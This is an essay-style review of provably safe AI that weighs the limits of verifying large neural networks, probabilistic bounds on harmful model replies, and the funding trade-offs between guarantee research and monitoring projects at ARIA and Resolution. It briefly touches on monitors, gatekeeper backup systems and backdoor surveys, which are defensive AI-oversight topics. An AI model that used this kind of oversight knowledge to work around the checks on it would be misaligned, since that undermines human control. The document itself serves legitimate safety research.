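They also give a simple rule for errors that remain. If the model has at most a probability δ of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

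(1 − δ)ⁿ

If δ is one in a million and a controller takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.6% over an hour, 92% over a day and only about 7% over a month. This is one reason to certify an AI for short periods, though a month of one-hour certificates carries the same total risk as a month-long certificate unless someone uses the breaks to check the model against new data and correct it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the same kind of monitor and backup system that ARIA planned for its gatekeeper.

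They also argue, less persuasively, that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only what will happen along one route, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The attacker's model may also be a neural network that nobody else can understand.

### Networks too large to verify

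Hatfield-Dodds's first objection is that a model with only a few billion parameters is already far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the limit at roughly ten million parameters. Above that, it says, tools run out of time or give bounds that are too loose.

An example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how bounds become loose. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these results to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that tracks only the two ranges doesn't account for both results depending on the same inputs, so it gives a range of −4 to 4. If every layer doubled the width in this way, the range after 60 layers would be more than 10¹⁸ times too wide.

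Better tools track these connections, which takes more memory. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the problem into cases according to which artificial neurons are on or off. Fifty undecided neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives a good picture of what is practical. In the main part of the contest, the winning tool proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082. Some of the test problems came from real engineering, including a set that used networks of up to 680,000 parameters to predict settings for a power grid. The tools had to check something similar to what a grid operator would want, namely whether those settings stayed close enough to the limits on power lines, generators and voltages when demand varied around a known case.

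The contest's vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had only 68,000–76,000 parameters and two or three layers because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. They labelled only about 60% of images correctly. The tools had 100 seconds per image to prove that no change of up to 1/255 in each colour value would alter the label. The contest also included a classifier with 138 million parameters, but it was an older type that does not use attention.

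Depth is a difficulty as well as the number of parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about 1.07 billion parameters, using 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. But the network had only one hidden layer, so errors had little chance to build up. When they divided deeper networks between two processors to save memory, the bounds for a six-layer network moved by more than 700 units. A second way of dividing the work left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%.

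Researchers have made some progress toward guarantees for parts of language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shortened proofs about the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list, by using an understanding of how they do it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounded the output of artificial test transformers with up to 265,000 parameters, taking about 54 seconds per input. Its bounds were about a fifth as wide as those from a simple method that tracks only ranges of values.

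GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still hard to verify. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) separately certifies each of its 144 attention heads, the units that relate words to one another. For a single head, the simple method's error was 5.7 to 19 times the true range of movement. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a short program and proved several of its properties for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. According to the paper, this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

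The most impressive result on a large model comes from *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which bounds the probability that a model's reply to one prompt will break a rule, without analysing the network's interior. Its program builds a tree of possible replies, starting with the most likely words, and adds up their probabilities. If it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 60% and unacceptable ones with 5%, the remaining 35% is undecided, so the probability of an unacceptable reply is between 5% and 40%. The program keeps exploring until this range is narrow enough or it reaches its computing limit.

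The program works on models with up to 70 billion parameters and takes about two minutes per prompt. But the replies were at most 32 tokens (about two dozen words) long. With Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on toxicity was 21.5 percentage points. The program also sets aside up to 1% of the probability at each step to save time, so with these settings it could not get close to a bound of one in a million.

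Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if the chance of an acceptable reply was at least 90%. Their safest model on the toxicity test met this standard on 142 of 300 prompts. The prompts were meant to provoke bad answers, so toxic replies should be less common in ordinary use. Even so, a guarantee that allows a 10% chance of harm is very weak. The bounds also depend on which replies a separate AI classifier labelled as toxic.

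Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful replies. They prove a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The table puts the larger results beside the small transformers, along with the image classifiers that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson built to be certifiable.

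| Network | Parameters | What the result covers | Tightness | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | tiny changes to one image | proved, disproved or undecided | up to 100 seconds per image |
| Test transformers | up to 265,000 | small changes to one input | a fifth as wide as the simple method | 54 seconds per input |
| One hidden layer | 1.07 billion | small changes to inputs | not reported | 27 GB of memory |
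| Certifiable image classifiers | up to 2 billion | tiny changes to one image | 41% of test images correct and certified | one run per image |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | toxicity of a short reply to one prompt | average gap of 21.5 points | about two minutes per prompt |

This evidence mostly supports the objection for frontier models, though the ten-million-parameter limit is too simple. Researchers can now calculate sound bounds for one prompt and a short reply on a model with 70 billion parameters, about a fortieth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they cannot do this for every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a tool that treats the model as a black box would in the worst case have to try them all. It suggests restricting the inputs to a set with a simple structure that a proof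 can use.

Some supporters of guarantees would avoid verifying large neural networks altogether. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful systems to run on ordinary code, with neural networks used to discover the algorithms and proofs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated tool worked out how a network added numbers and rewrote the method in Python. His team then proved in Dafny that the method was correct for all numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so someone would still have to deal with the risks of the networks that remained in use.

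Dalrymple and colleagues would check an AI's proposed action or plan instead. This can be much easier, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. This approach largely answers the objection about size, but it makes the guarantee depend even more on the specification and the world model.

### Guarantees that come too late

A method that is not ready until 2034 will not help with a dangerous AI that a company releases in 2029. Funders who expect very powerful AI within a few years may therefore reject a project even if they think it will eventually succeed.

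Dalrymple and colleagues respond by proposing a range of projects that would produce something useful at each stage. Secure software, tamper-proof sensors and remote off switches might be ready long before any guarantee about a general AI. They also expect later guarantees to cost less, because researchers can reuse a good specification and verification method on the next system, while thorough testing has to start again each time.

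In the same talk, Tegmark proposes a law against AI with general human-level abilities unless it has a quantitative safety bound, and compares this with the rules for new medicines. If every country enforced such a law, safety guarantees would no longer risk coming too late. No country has one, so funders have to plan for a deadline they do not control.

The most hopeful reply is that AI will speed up the research. Omohundro said in the 2024 discussion that several experts expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. If anything, that forecast was too cautious. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in a plane that had been open for 80 years.

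### How doubt becomes a budget

A funder can combine doubts about success and timing in one formula:

expected value = p × q × B

Here p is the chance that the research succeeds, q is the chance that it is ready in time, and B is the benefit if both happen. The figures in this example are invented. A funder has £20 million to spend on one project. A successful guarantee would prevent £5 billion of harm, but only if it is ready before the AI it is meant for arrives. Each year, if that AI has not yet arrived, there is a 20% chance that it will. So q is 0.8 raised to the number of years the research takes, or 51% for three years, 33% for five and 17% for eight.

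The alternative is a project of the same cost to improve monitoring. It would prevent only £100 million of harm, but it has an 80% chance of success and would be ready in a year. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 × £100 million, or £64 million. The table gives the expected value of the guarantee project in millions of pounds.

| Chance of success | Ready in 3 years | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 8 years |
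|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 16 | 8 |
| 3% | 77 | 49 | 25 |
| 5% | 128 | 82 | 42 |
| 10% | 256 | 164 | 84 |

To beat monitoring, the guarantee project needs a chance of success above 2.5% if it takes three years, or above 7.6% if it takes eight. Nobody can reliably tell a 2.5% chance from a 7.6% chance for research that has never been done, so two careful funders with the same aims could reach opposite decisions.

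The result also depends heavily on B. If the guarantee would prevent £50 billion of harm, every figure in the table is ten times higher, and even a 1% chance of success in eight years is worth £84 million. This helps explain why people who fear that AI could kill everyone are more willing to fund research that is unlikely to succeed.

Grantmakers also have to consider what would happen without their money. If frontier labs have an 80% chance of producing the same result anyway, the grant adds only a fifth of the value in the table, and the best entry falls from £256 million to £51 million, less than the monitoring project. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award in 2025 for a similar reason. It said at the time that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, so the cancellation is weak evidence that it had come to think guarantees impossible.

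Useful by-products, however, would raise the guarantee project's value. If it has an even chance of producing tools worth £100 million, whether or not it succeeds, that adds £50 million to every entry. A project with a 3% chance of success in eight years would then be worth £75 million, more than monitoring. This is the strongest argument for the staged approach that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, and a reason to favour projects whose tools other people would use.

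A funder can also improve its chance of a success by backing several projects, especially if they take different approaches. Resolution admits that all its lines of research could fail, but hopes that any one success would be valuable. Ten independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. If they all depend on the same missing idea, such as a workable definition of safe behaviour, that chance may be little better than 5%.

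### Wait for better models, or spend now?

ARIA and Resolution responded differently to the same progress in AI. ARIA stopped funding work on abilities that it expected frontier labs to develop soon anyway. Resolution argues that AI agents have made theoretical research cheaper, so a large investment can now achieve much more. It planned to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if its automated research went well.

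The case for waiting is strongest for writing proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and that programming languages researchers now routinely put their definitions and results into Lean or Rocq. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem so quickly that a long proof a funder pays people to write by hand today may cost a fraction as much in two years, although the computing can still be expensive.

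We can learn much less about specifications from such results, because mathematicians had already stated Fermat's theorem and Erdős's conjecture precisely. No program can detect that a specification fails to capture what people want. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small neural networks that a language model writes from a specification, gives the example of a specification with an out-of-date tax schedule. The network would calculate the wrong tax, but its certificate would still be valid. Resolution similarly thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

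World models depend on evidence as well as reasoning. An engineer needs records of storms to estimate how often a storm brings down two power lines at once. A better AI could analyse the records faster and find patterns people had missed, but it could not supply data that nobody had collected.

This difference affects the best time to start. Suppose a guarantee needs two years of work on the specification and world model, then three years of work on the proof, and that AI models two years from now will cut the proof work to six months. The table uses the same 20% annual chance that the dangerous AI arrives.

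| Plan | Ready after | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and use today's methods throughout | 5 years | 33% |
| Wait two years, then start | 4.5 years | 37% |
| Write the specification and world model now, then use the new models for the proof | 2.5 years | 57% |

Waiting is slightly better than starting now and ignoring new models, but starting now and adopting them later is much better than either. Even if future models also cut the first stage to six months, a team that waited would need three years in all and have a 51% chance of finishing in time. Waiting would save a lot of labour, though, so a funder with little money might still prefer it.

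Another reason not to wait is that good security takes time and money to build, and Resolution expects labs to limit access to their strongest models, perhaps to organisations that have it. But early spending can also leave other new groups short of researchers. Resolution acknowledges that it may hire experienced people whom those groups need, and it does not plan to train people who still need much mentoring.

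Even if theory is cheap, experiments are still needed, and they could reduce the doubts that Resolution's simplifying assumptions leave. Resolution also warns that some mistakes by AI researchers will be very hard to catch because they will be about which questions matter.

The two funders' decisions therefore conflict less than they first appear to. ARIA declined to pay for general abilities that labs have commercial reasons to develop, while Resolution wants to use those abilities on questions that labs mostly neglect. Neither decision does much to support detailed world models of particular systems such as power grids, which are among the least likely things to become cheap if funders wait. ARIA's applications strand was paying for some of that work before ARIA cancelled its second phase.
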